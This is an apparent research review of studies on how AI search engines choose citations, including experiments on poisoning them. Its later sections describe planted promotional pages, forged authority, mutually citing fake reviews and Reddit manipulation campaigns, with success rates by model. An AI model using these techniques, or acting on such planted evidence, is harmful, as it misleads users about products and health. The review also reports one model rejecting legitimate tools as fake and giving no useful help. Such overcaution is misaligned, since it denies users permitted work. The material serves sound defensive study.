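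Only two features passed all five tests on home internet, and both measure how closely a page resembles the questions. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations, and pages whose title was one standard deviation closer had 14.1% more. The title effect came from Gemini and Perplexity. It was −0.2% for ChatGPT, which rewrites questions heavily before it searches.

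No feature passed all five tests on the internet providers' own websites. Their pages come from shared templates and vary little, which makes any effect hard to detect. On software vendors' own pages, a closer title match was associated with 33.6% more citations and passed all five tests.

Some of this effect probably comes from a page's topic rather than its wording. A shop's page about choosing a kettle resembles questions about kettles more than its returns page does, and engines should cite it more for those questions. Giving the returns page a title about kettles would not make it answer them. Writing pages that answer people's questions still seems like sound advice, but the percentages don't predict how much a new title would help an existing page.

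### Why retrieval explains more than the page

Pages' citation counts on odd days correlated closely with their counts on even days (0.82), and Chen and Koudas estimate that only about a tenth of the variation in the 90-day counts came from day-to-day chance. So engines repeatedly cited some pages more than others from the same website, and the page features mostly did not explain why.

To look for the reasons, the researchers sent the home internet questions to the engines' programming interfaces (APIs) another 13 times, up to 7 October 2026. ChatGPT's API responses include its search queries and the ranked list of pages they returned. ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. All 22,315 web addresses it cited came from its searches.

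How often ChatGPT retrieved a page and how high the page ranked in the results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. Retrieval explains more because ChatGPT can't cite a page in an answer if its searches for that answer don't return the page. Two kettle pages on one site can have equally good titles and similar FAQ blocks, but if one appears in the results for 40 questions and the other for two, the first has 20 times as many chances to be cited.

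However, 2.8% is not an upper limit on what better content can achieve. Retrieval is the last step before citation, so it may predict citation better than page features do, even though a page's text affects whether the engine retrieves it. The page features also measure how well a page matches the user's questions, whereas the search system compares it with ChatGPT's rewritten queries. The result does fit the finding by Tian and colleagues that most of the gain from repairing a page came from retrieval.

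In the software market, retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page features 10.0%. With only 629 pages, that difference was not statistically significant.

### An engine's results are not Google's results

Publishers can't easily target the search queries ChatGPT writes. ChatGPT's queries kept 43% of the words in the user's question, while 23% added the current year and 28% added a brand the user had not named. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

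A high Google ranking is not a reliable substitute either. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries and 99% from Bing's top 30. Even Gemini, which searches through Google, cited pages outside Google's top 50 in 93% of cases. For about half of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, though, Google's top 50 did include another page from the same website or the page itself.

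This weakens the conclusion of Puerto and colleagues that ordinary search engine optimization helps more than rewriting, because a page that ranks first on Google may not be in the model's input. Pages with more links from other websites, a traditional goal of search optimization, did get more citations, mostly from Gemini. But the researchers counted the links after the citations, so a page may have gained links because engines cited it.

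The cited pages also change over time. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week periods. Across the three engines, 63% to 67% of the variation between pages of a website was repeatable within a period, but for ChatGPT only 14% of it was still shared ten weeks later. A shop that adds an FAQ block in June and counts its citations in September could therefore see a large rise or fall unrelated to the block. To measure the block's effect, the shop would need to compare the page with unchanged pages on the same site.

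### Experiments on source order and brand names

Some of the advantage of a high rank on ChatGPT is position bias, meaning that the model favours pages for being listed first, regardless of how useful they are. Chen and Koudas tested this by giving the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders and without further searching. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate was 57% to 59% in every position.

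A second experiment tested whether brand and publisher names affect which products a model recommends. Each prompt contained a real question, descriptions of five products, and an excerpt about each product from another website. The researchers showed or hid the names and asked the model for its top three products. Because the model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, they compared the effect of showing names with the change from repeating an identical prompt. Showing brand names changed the products' places in the top three 2.1 times as much as repetition did for ChatGPT and 3.3 times as much for Gemini. Publishers' names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 times for ChatGPT and 1.6 times for Gemini.

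A famous name did not always help. The internet provider Spectrum reached ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. Spectrum's drop could reflect relevant knowledge about the company, since it mainly provides cable and many of the questions were about fiber.

To rule out that possibility, the researchers told the models that the names were randomly assigned and carried no information. The same product description still reached ChatGPT's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. The gap for Gemini was 18 points. This preference is an error, since the prompt left no legitimate reason to use the name. General instructions to ignore a source's identity similarly failed in tests by Khan and colleagues and by Song and colleagues.

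The models' existing knowledge of brands also affected their ordinary answers. Before the searches, the researchers asked each model, without web access, which brands it would recommend. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases when it had recommended that brand from memory, and in 11% when it had not. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the pages it cited named the brand. A well-known company can therefore be recommended even if none of its pages are cited.

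Small vendors depended more on what the engine found. When ChatGPT cited another website's page about a vendor, the odds that it named that vendor were 39.7 times as high in the software market and 4.2 times as high for the home internet brands. This is only an association, but it suggests that a mention in a review the engine retrieves may help a little-known kettle maker more than changes to its own pages.

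### How far do these results apply?

The models are small and cheap, and larger models may give less weight to order or names. All the questions are commercial ones that the researchers wrote for organisations that use their monitoring platform, so the results may not hold for questions about health or news. Apart from the experiments on order and names, the results are associations.

The APIs may also retrieve different pages than the ChatGPT website does. Jiang and colleagues also sent the questions from their study of the website to matching models through the API. The API retrieved only about 23% of the pages that the website cited, and pages from about 38% of the cited sites. Adding five pages of Google results raised these figures to 26–28% and about half, respectively. Chen and Koudas may still be right about how citation works, but their lists of retrieved pages could differ a lot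 from what an ordinary user's question would bring up.

### Where the studies agree

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, analysed about two million citations by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The citations came from answers to questions about 19 business software companies. Both work for Discovered Labs, whose platform for measuring AI visibility supplied the data. They used the same five tests as Chen and Koudas, so the two studies may miss the same things.

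The table compares their findings within websites with those of Jiang and colleagues, who studied which of the retrieved pages ChatGPT cited.

| Feature | Chen and Koudas | Moore and Dunne | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the questions | More citations | More citations | Not tested |
| FAQ block | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Named author | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested |
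| Page speed | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Links to other sites | No clear effect | Fewer citations | Not tested |
| Older page | Slightly fewer citations | Direction changed between periods | No clear effect |
| Retrieved repeatedly | More citations | Not tested | More citations |
| High in the retrieved list | More citations | Not tested | More citations |

Moore and Dunne's main analysis, on 4,015 pages, puts the effect of an FAQ block between a loss of about 2% and a gain of about 9%. This is the best available limit on how much adding one could help, at least for software companies. The page speed results show how unreliable comparisons across websites are. Faster pages had more citations in one study and fewer in the other before the researchers accounted for the website, but the effect disappeared in both studies when they compared pages within the same website.

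The studies differ on how much the wording matters. Pages whose word overlap with the questions was one standard deviation higher had about 30% more citations in Moore and Dunne's data and 9.1% more in Chen and Koudas's. The effect was much larger on the pages of the companies for which analysts had written the questions than on competitors' pages, perhaps because those questions echoed the way each company describes its own products. The relationship also predicted later citations poorly, as an equation fitted to the earlier citations explained only 1.8% of the variation in April 2026. Some details of the paper are also unreliable. For example, its text describes page length as a robust predictor, but its full table shows no significant effect.

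The studies also disagree about how much the website itself matters. Moore and Dunne state that most of the variation lies between websites, but in their data the website alone explains 32% of it. Chen and Koudas estimate that the website explains 13% of the variation for home internet and 9% for software.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well each signal predicted which pages ChatGPT cited, using the *AUC*, the probability that a cited page scores higher than an uncited one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scoring pages by how often they appeared in other runs of the same question gave an AUC of 0.62 in the 5.3 Instant setting and 0.65 in 5.5 Instant. Scoring them by position in the list gave 0.56 and 0.62. Both signals predicted citations modestly better than chance, and ChatGPT still cited about a fifth of the candidates listed after 15th place.

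The engines also cite different kinds of site. On home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Moore and Dunne found a similar contrast for software. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) used one vendor's index of AI answers about large American companies and found that video and community sites received a median of 21% of citations from Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but between 0.6% and 9.2% from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. A video about a kettle might therefore be cited often in AI Overviews but rarely in ChatGPT.

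### How many cited pages did a machine write?

None of these studies recorded whether a person or a model wrote the cited pages. Source bias in retrievers suggests that engines might favour machine-written pages, but the tests of that bias ranked each page against a rewrite of itself.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the services' ordinary websites. They extracted the text of 19,154 cited pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as machine-written.

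| Engine | Cited pages classed as machine-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The researchers describe these shares as relative to all the pages an engine cited, which would include pages whose text they could not extract, so the shares are probably somewhat low. Two thirds of the websites that contributed any machine-written pages contributed only one.

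### Why a share of citations does not show a preference

Whether 16% is high depends on how many of the available pages were machine-written. Suppose an engine cites ten of 100 available pages about kettles, and a model wrote two of those ten. That is twice the number expected by chance if models wrote ten of the 100 pages, but fewer than expected if they wrote 30. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested only cited pages, so their figures measure how often users meet machine-written sources, as they intended, but not whether engines favour those sources.

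Differences between engines are hard to interpret for the same reason. Copilot may prefer machine-written pages more strongly than ChatGPT does, or its searches may return more of them.

In *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, Ahrefs, which sells search optimization software, classed 8.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews as purely human-written, compared with 25.8% of the 900,000 new web pages in its earlier sample. A suitable comparison is hard to find. Ahrefs acknowledges that many cited pages are not new. A bigger problem is that most new pages do not answer any of the questions in the sample, so Google was never choosing between them and the cited pages. The useful comparison is with pages that the engine retrieved for the same question but did not cite. Chen and Koudas's method of replaying questions could supply those for ChatGPT.

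### What detector errors do

A detector makes two kinds of error. If models wrote a share *p* of the pages, the share that it classes as machine-written is

observed share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f,

where *m* is the share of machine-written pages that it misses and *f* is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags.

In Allaham and Diakopoulos's tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts and caught all 200 texts written by recent models. It did worse on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written news, missing 31.4% of them if a model wrote them all. With a miss rate of *m* = 0.314 and a false-positive rate of *f* = 0, an observed share of 16% implies a true share of 0.16/0.686, or about 23%.

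The researchers therefore treat 16% as a lower bound, but this assumes that *f* is close to zero on the pages that engines cite. The 200 human texts were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from before 2022. Today's company pages, which people may have polished with writing software, could be harder to classify than these. If Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of human-written pages, the true share would be about 17%, and at higher error rates it would fall below 16%.

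Detector errors can also distort a comparison between cited and available pages. Suppose models wrote 20% of the cited pages and 10% of the available ones, a ratio of 2. A detector that misses 31.4% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would flag 17.7% and 11.4%, a ratio of about 1.6, which understates the preference for machine-written text. But if the detector tends to flag polished human prose and engines tend to cite polished pages, the cited pages will seem to contain more machine-written text even if the engines have no preference for it.

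### Comparing pages at the same search rank

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper comparison by studying Google's AI Overviews on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google's term for subjects such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. The Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for retrieval rank.

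Controlling for rank means comparing documents at similar positions in the search results. This rules out the possibility that machine-written pages get more citations only because they rank higher. They could still get more citations for reasons other than being machine-written, such as answering the question more directly or coming from different kinds of website.

The difference also came mainly from citations to pages outside the retrieved results. These pages have no rank to control for, and nobody outside Google knows which other pages they competed with. The AI Overview may have favoured machine-written text when it chose its sources, or Google may have run additional searches that happened to return more of it. The study is therefore evidence that these Overviews cite machine-written pages at a higher rate, but not that the writing style is the cause.

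### Are the cited websites less credible?

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the Overviews cited higher-rated websites than the ordinary results shown with them. A preference for machine-written or merely authoritative-sounding text might be expected to have the opposite effect. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They scored websites from 0 to 1 on a scale that combines expert and public ratings of news sources. Sites cited in the Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of ordinary results. The cited sites averaged higher in all 19 subject categories, and significantly higher in 16.

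An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search. That study sorted websites into broad classes and used a fixed set of queries from before AI Overviews were so widespread. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, as could changes Google has made since.

The comparison is incomplete because the scale covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results. Most of the unrated pages were on social platforms or brands' own websites. Five websites supplied 47% of the links on the results pages, so the lower average depends heavily on how the scale rates those sites. About half of the searches were about sports. The result also doesn't show that the Overview's model weighs credibility, because 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page and Google may have selected them by some other process.

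This finding is compatible with a higher citation rate for machine-written pages. The scale rates websites rather than individual pages, so a machine-written page on a well-known site gets the site's score. Allaham and Diakopoulos found apparently machine-written pages among the citations to the *Times of India* and to a US government archive of medical papers.

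## What happens when the well-presented text is false?

A highly rated website can still publish false pages. Most of the experiments so far held the facts fixed or did not check them. A harder case is a page that looks like good evidence but exists to promote something false, such as a glowing review of a kettle that does not exist.

### Planted pages among real search results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called SearchGEO. Its 44 questions, such as which supplement or password manager to choose, are split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and had GPT-5.4 mini write material promoting it. Each of 13 models then searched for an answer and received up to ten previously saved Google results, with one or three replaced by the planted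 material.

The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the model recommended the invented product. No model recommended it in the 572 runs without planted material.

| Type of planted material | Average of the 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text that states the claim as fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet with a claim that the page itself lacks | 1.2% | 4.5% |
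| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages, one with forged authority, that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, but false evidence often did. The contrast was clearest for Gemini 3 Flash, where hidden text telling the model what to recommend worked in 2.3% of cases, and text hidden in the same places but presenting the claim as fact worked in 18.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse commands. A false review contains no command, so this training gives little protection against it.

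The models differed even more than the types of attack did.

| Model | All six types | Three pages that seem independent | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
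| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Three of the six attack types rarely worked on any model, which keeps the overall rates low. A manipulator would choose the types that work, so the two right-hand columns give a better idea of the risk.

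In all four families with more than one model, the smaller or cheaper models were more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper model could get a less safe one without knowing it. Searching more did not reliably protect a model. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 3.6 searches per question and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 1.4, which suggests that GPT-5.4 mini relied more on what it had learned in training.

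GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the planted pages and graded the answers, which could have made its own score look better than it should. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, and at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's results changed. Claude Opus 4.7 also checked a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's grades and agreed with all of them.

Success also varied by subject. Pages that cited one another succeeded in 65.7% of cases on consumer technology and 42.0% on law, but 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance. Models may have learned more established advice on health and finance, which would make an unknown brand harder to promote.

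### Attacks that fail but still change the answer

An answer can move towards a manipulator's aim without recommending the product, for example by saying that a new brand is worth considering. Chen and colleagues scored this movement from 0 to 1 by comparing each answer with the one the same model gave without planted pages. Among answers that didn't recommend the product, 15.0% still moved by at least 0.3 when the attack used pages that cited one another, compared with 2.5% when it used hidden instructions. The 2.5% is a rough guide to how much answers vary anyway, so most of the 15.0% is probably a real effect.

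The models also overrated their own corrupted answers. On the consumer technology questions, GPT-5.4 mini rated the credibility of answers without being told whether there had been an attack. It gave the answers that recommended the invented product an average of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written those answers gave them 0.61.

### False corroboration

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a buyer thinks that an unknown kettle has a 20% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a favourable review is three times as likely for a good kettle as for a bad one. After *k* independent favourable reviews, the odds are

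(1/4) × 3ᵏ,

so the chance that the kettle is good rises to 43% after one review, 69% after two and 87% after three. If one person wrote all three, the last two add nothing and the chance should stay at 43%. *False corroboration* is the appearance of independent agreement between texts with a common origin.

Chen and colleagues tested how the number of sources affects the attack success rate on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 39% with one planted page, 55% with two that seemed independent, and 77% with three. Repeating a single page with forged authority up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results.

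This pattern would be sensible if the three different pages (a review, a news story and a forum post) had different authors. The model ignored the obvious copies but did not detect that one author wrote all three different pages, which was hard to tell from their text. These pages also contained more material than the copies, so extra arguments, rather than the number of apparent sources, could explain some of the increase.

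Repetition had a large effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, where repeating one user's table swayed models almost as much as having two users agree. Those models were smaller than SearchGEO's, and they saw only two or three tables, so a single copy gave one side a majority. In SearchGEO, even three copies were a minority of the ten results. The difference in model size or in the share of copies could explain why the two studies' results conflict.

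For all ten models outside the Gemini family, pages linked by citations worked at least as well as pages that seemed independent. The citations should have weakened the case for the invented product, because a review that relies on an earlier study isn't independent of it. The linked pages also included a forged authority, which may explain the result, but the researchers did not test the citations without it.

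### A defensive prompt

Three of the more vulnerable models were tested with a defensive prompt. Its instructions were to rank sources by reliability, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything retrieved as potentially hostile. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

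Three planted pages can appear to satisfy such a prompt's demand for independent sources. Chen and colleagues argue that a defence has to trace where claims come from, which a prompt cannot do by itself.

The software around a model also affects the results. Running the same three models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, lowered the overall rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. For a single page with forged authority, Gemini's rate rose by 31.8 points. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused this.

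### Rejecting what is real

A model could score 0% on SearchGEO by never recommending an unfamiliar brand. All the promoted products were invented, so the 44 questions cannot show whether a resistant model recognises false evidence or distrusts every unfamiliar brand. That distrust would hurt a small company that makes a good kettle.

Chen and colleagues ran a separate test for *false rejection*, which is when a model rejects something legitimate because it suspects manipulation. They asked models for help choosing add-ons that let OpenClaw do tasks such as booking flights or running a payroll. Ten cases included only real search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model on the main test, rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of these cases and gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4 mini gave a reasonable answer in all ten.

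GPT-5.4 mini resisted nearly every attack on the main test, but when the researchers planted three pages promoting an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had done worse than GPT-5.4 mini on the main test, rejected the add-on every time. Resistance in one kind of task therefore did not carry over to another.

The size of the false rejection problem is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not make this mistake in three cases about a rival assistant or eight about ordinary developer tools, so the cause may be specific to OpenClaw. The stakes also mattered, since the model no longer called OpenClaw fake or unsafe in versions of four tasks where the add-on could only read information. However, it still gave no useful answer in three of them.

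### Does the search return the planted page?

SearchGEO assumes that the search engine always returns the planted pages for the questions they target. The researchers put them into the results themselves. In practice, the chance of success is

P(recommended) = P(page returned) × P(recommended, if returned).

SearchGEO sets the probability that a search returns the planted pages to 1. If a search returned them only a fifth of the time, the average of 37.2% for pages that cite one another would fall to about 7%.

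*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured both factors. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The study tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers looked at pages that already rank well and that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads, rather than assuming that a new page would rank well.

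On 176 questions in 11 topics, such sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. The agents kept retrieving the same pages for differently worded questions, so one altered page could reach many users. The researchers simulated such an alteration by adding a sentence that promoted an invented product or service to a search result before the agent received it. They changed nothing on the real web, and the sentence had no effect unless the search returned that page anyway.

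| System and questions | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, if returned | Report named the invention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, 11 topics | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM, 11 topics | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink, 11 topics | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Co-STORM, 460 supplement questions | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 38% to 51% of all reports, but its results show that this rate covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%.

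On the supplement questions, the attack depended heavily on retrieval. These questions were more varied, so a single page appeared in the results for fewer of them. When it did appear, Co-STORM named the invented compound about as often as it had named inventions on the other topics. Where official health sites dominated the results, as they did for weight loss supplements, the agents seldom retrieved the same community page twice, so the attack had almost no opportunity to work.

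An outsider would probably get lower retrieval rates than these. The researchers chose each target after seeing which pages the agents retrieved. They also placed the sentence in the search snippet, but a real search engine might never quote a new comment from a long thread. In a version with whole threads and three altered pages per topic, the added text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the reports still named the invention in 18% to 31% of all runs.

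The second factor may be out of date, since GPT-4o mini is from 2024 and SearchGEO found large differences among newer models. Commercial agents may also rely less on community pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in reports by OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers did not attack either product, because that would have required publishing false material.

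### Blocking and filtering community pages

Blocking eight community sites removed this route into Co-STORM's reports. The average quality score, given by another model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse. Their argument depends on losses the score may not measure, such as people's first-hand experience of a product. That is plausible, but the drop they measured is small.

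A perplexity filter, which removes unusual text, would mostly have discarded real comments, because the snippets with planted text were more predictable than genuine ones. Comparing finished reports did not help either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so an altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the same topic were to each other.

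### How online communities reacted

Planted text must also survive moderation, which the simulation left out. Triedman told 404 Media, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies" on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The volunteers who moderate a forum therefore help determine what an assistant recommends to people who never visit that forum.

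Moderators of Reddit's r/biohackers community said that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy were posting there to influence AI answers. As Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, the moderators banned separate posts on both subjects and confined discussion to weekly threads. One moderator said that some accounts look like those of ordinary users, and worried about punishing people who had done nothing wrong. The ban also restricts honest users who have a question about peptides.

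Zhang and colleagues write that communities changed their moderation after an early version of the paper became public. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) dates the r/biohackers announcement to late May and says the companies' campaign prompted it, so it is unclear how much the study contributed.

Reddit itself also removes such material. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that the company's AI tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. These figures don't measure how much covert promotion remains.

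One marketing experiment shows that planted content can influence AI answers before moderators remove it. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes a 60-day test in which Otterly.AI, an AI visibility company, created four Reddit communities and filled them with artificial engagement. AI answers cited the communities 474 times before Reddit deleted all four for content manipulation. Otterly.AI had described its method publicly, so a covert campaign might have lasted longer.

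### Evidence refined to look credible

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested false evidence that was more carefully made than a single promotional sentence. GPT-4.1 turned news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of subtlety, invented supporting evidence for each, and refined that evidence over several rounds until it looked credible. Unlike the impossible statistics in the workplace chats, the evidence was meant to contain nothing that a reader could easily disprove.

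Each model rated its belief in a claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows average ratings for the subtlest claims. The last two columns show the effect of a warning written by another model and placed before the evidence.

| Model | No evidence | Unrefined evidence | Refined evidence | With warning by GPT-4.1 | With warning by Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
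| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.45 |

Unrefined evidence had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. Refined evidence moved all four from disbelief to belief. Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-turbo without reasoning also crossed the midpoint of the scale.

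Across all seven models and all levels of subtlety, belief rose by an average of 93.0%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are both 100% increases. The average belief score for the subtlest claims rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

When Qwen-turbo was given refined evidence, its belief in false claims was 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on than with it off. This comparison covers only one model. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favor coherence, even when the premises are false.

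The evidence also affected the models' advice. On 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of cases after reading the evidence, often from a cautious option to a riskier one. Qwen2.5 72B changed its recommendation in 37.6%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since Ye and colleagues found that models acting as judges change some verdicts even when they repeat an identical task.

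GPT-5's shift seems to conflict with SearchGEO, where GPT-5.4 mini almost never recommended an invented product on the main questions. But at least seven of the ten results in SearchGEO were genuine, while the models here read only evidence for the false side and couldn't look anything up. Some increase in belief is reasonable under those conditions, especially as human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. The experts did not rate their belief in the claims, so the study can't show whether people would have been less persuaded.

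### Warning about the intent behind the evidence

Wan and colleagues call their remedy *Deceptive Intent Shielding*. Because the false evidence is hard to disprove, a second model describes how it may be meant to deceive, for example by quoting selectively, and the reader model sees this description first. Warnings by GPT-4.1 lowered belief in the false claims by an average of 31.8%, and those by Qwen2.5 72B by 11.0%. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to recognise. Even with GPT-4.1's warnings, the models believed the subtlest claims more than they had without any evidence.

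To show that intent is detectable, the researchers had GPT-5 classify whether each piece of evidence supported or opposed its claim. GPT-5 classified about 99% as supporting. But honest evidence also supports its claim, so this does not show that a model can tell deception from sincere argument.

The main results also cover only false claims. A warning about deceptive intent could lower belief in anything that follows it, including a true report that a kettle overheats. Testing the same warnings on true claims with real evidence would show whether they help a model distinguish true claims from false ones or only make it more suspicious of both.

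## Can models be made to discount style without judging sources worse?

Making a model give less weight to references or famous names protects its user from fakes, but may also lead the model to pass over good pages. Which effect is larger depends on what share of pages with these cues deserve the extra trust.

### When a cue deserves weight

Suppose half of all pages about kettles are good, and 80% of the good pages and 20% of the bad ones carry references. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a page with references is good:

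(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

A model with no other information about a page should therefore raise its estimate from 50% to 80% if the page has references. But publishers of bad pages could notice that references help and start inventing them.

| Share of bad pages without references that add fake ones | Chance that a page with references is good | Chance that a page without references is good | Verdicts that are right if the model trusts references |
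|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Half | 0.57 | 0.33 | 60% |
| All | 0.44 | 1.00 | 40% |

The last column is for a model that calls a page good if it has references and bad otherwise. A model that ignored references and guessed would be right 50% of the time. Guessing is therefore 30 points less accurate than relying on references when none are fake, but 10 points more accurate once every bad page has them. The two policies are equally accurate when three quarters of the bad pages that lacked references have added fake ones. Beyond that point, references are more common on bad pages than on good ones, so having them is evidence that a page is bad.

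The correct weight for the cue is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of good pages that have it to the share of bad pages that have it. In the three rows of the table, this weight is 1.39, 0.29 and −0.22. A model that learned the first value from older pages would give references far too much weight in the second row, where a weight of zero would be slightly too low.

Any method for reducing a preference therefore needs two tests, one with forged cues and one with honest cues.

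### Research papers with swapped credentials

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested whether instructions can make models ignore academic prestige. They wrote 250 research questions in 25 areas of computer science and gave each model ten candidate papers per question. Each entry showed the paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, and citation count, along with the authors' names, institutions and h-indices (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The model recommended one paper and gave a short reason.

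The papers' titles, abstracts and order stayed the same throughout. The swap condition exchanged the other details of high-standing and low-standing papers. For a question about sentiment analysis, for example, it swapped the details of a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations and a paper from a lesser-known venue with 60. The inflation condition gave a paper of middling standing an invented profile, such as an author with an h-index of 77 instead of 4.

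Across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap and 21.7% after the inflation. These rates cover three prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the question. The mild one also told the model to judge only technical contribution, methodology and relevance, and to ignore fame, institution, h-index and citation counts. The strong one told it to ignore all signs of prestige, including the venue, and to judge only the abstract.

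| Model | Changed by swap, all prompts | Changed by inflation, all prompts | Changed by swap, neutral prompt | Changed by swap, mild prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
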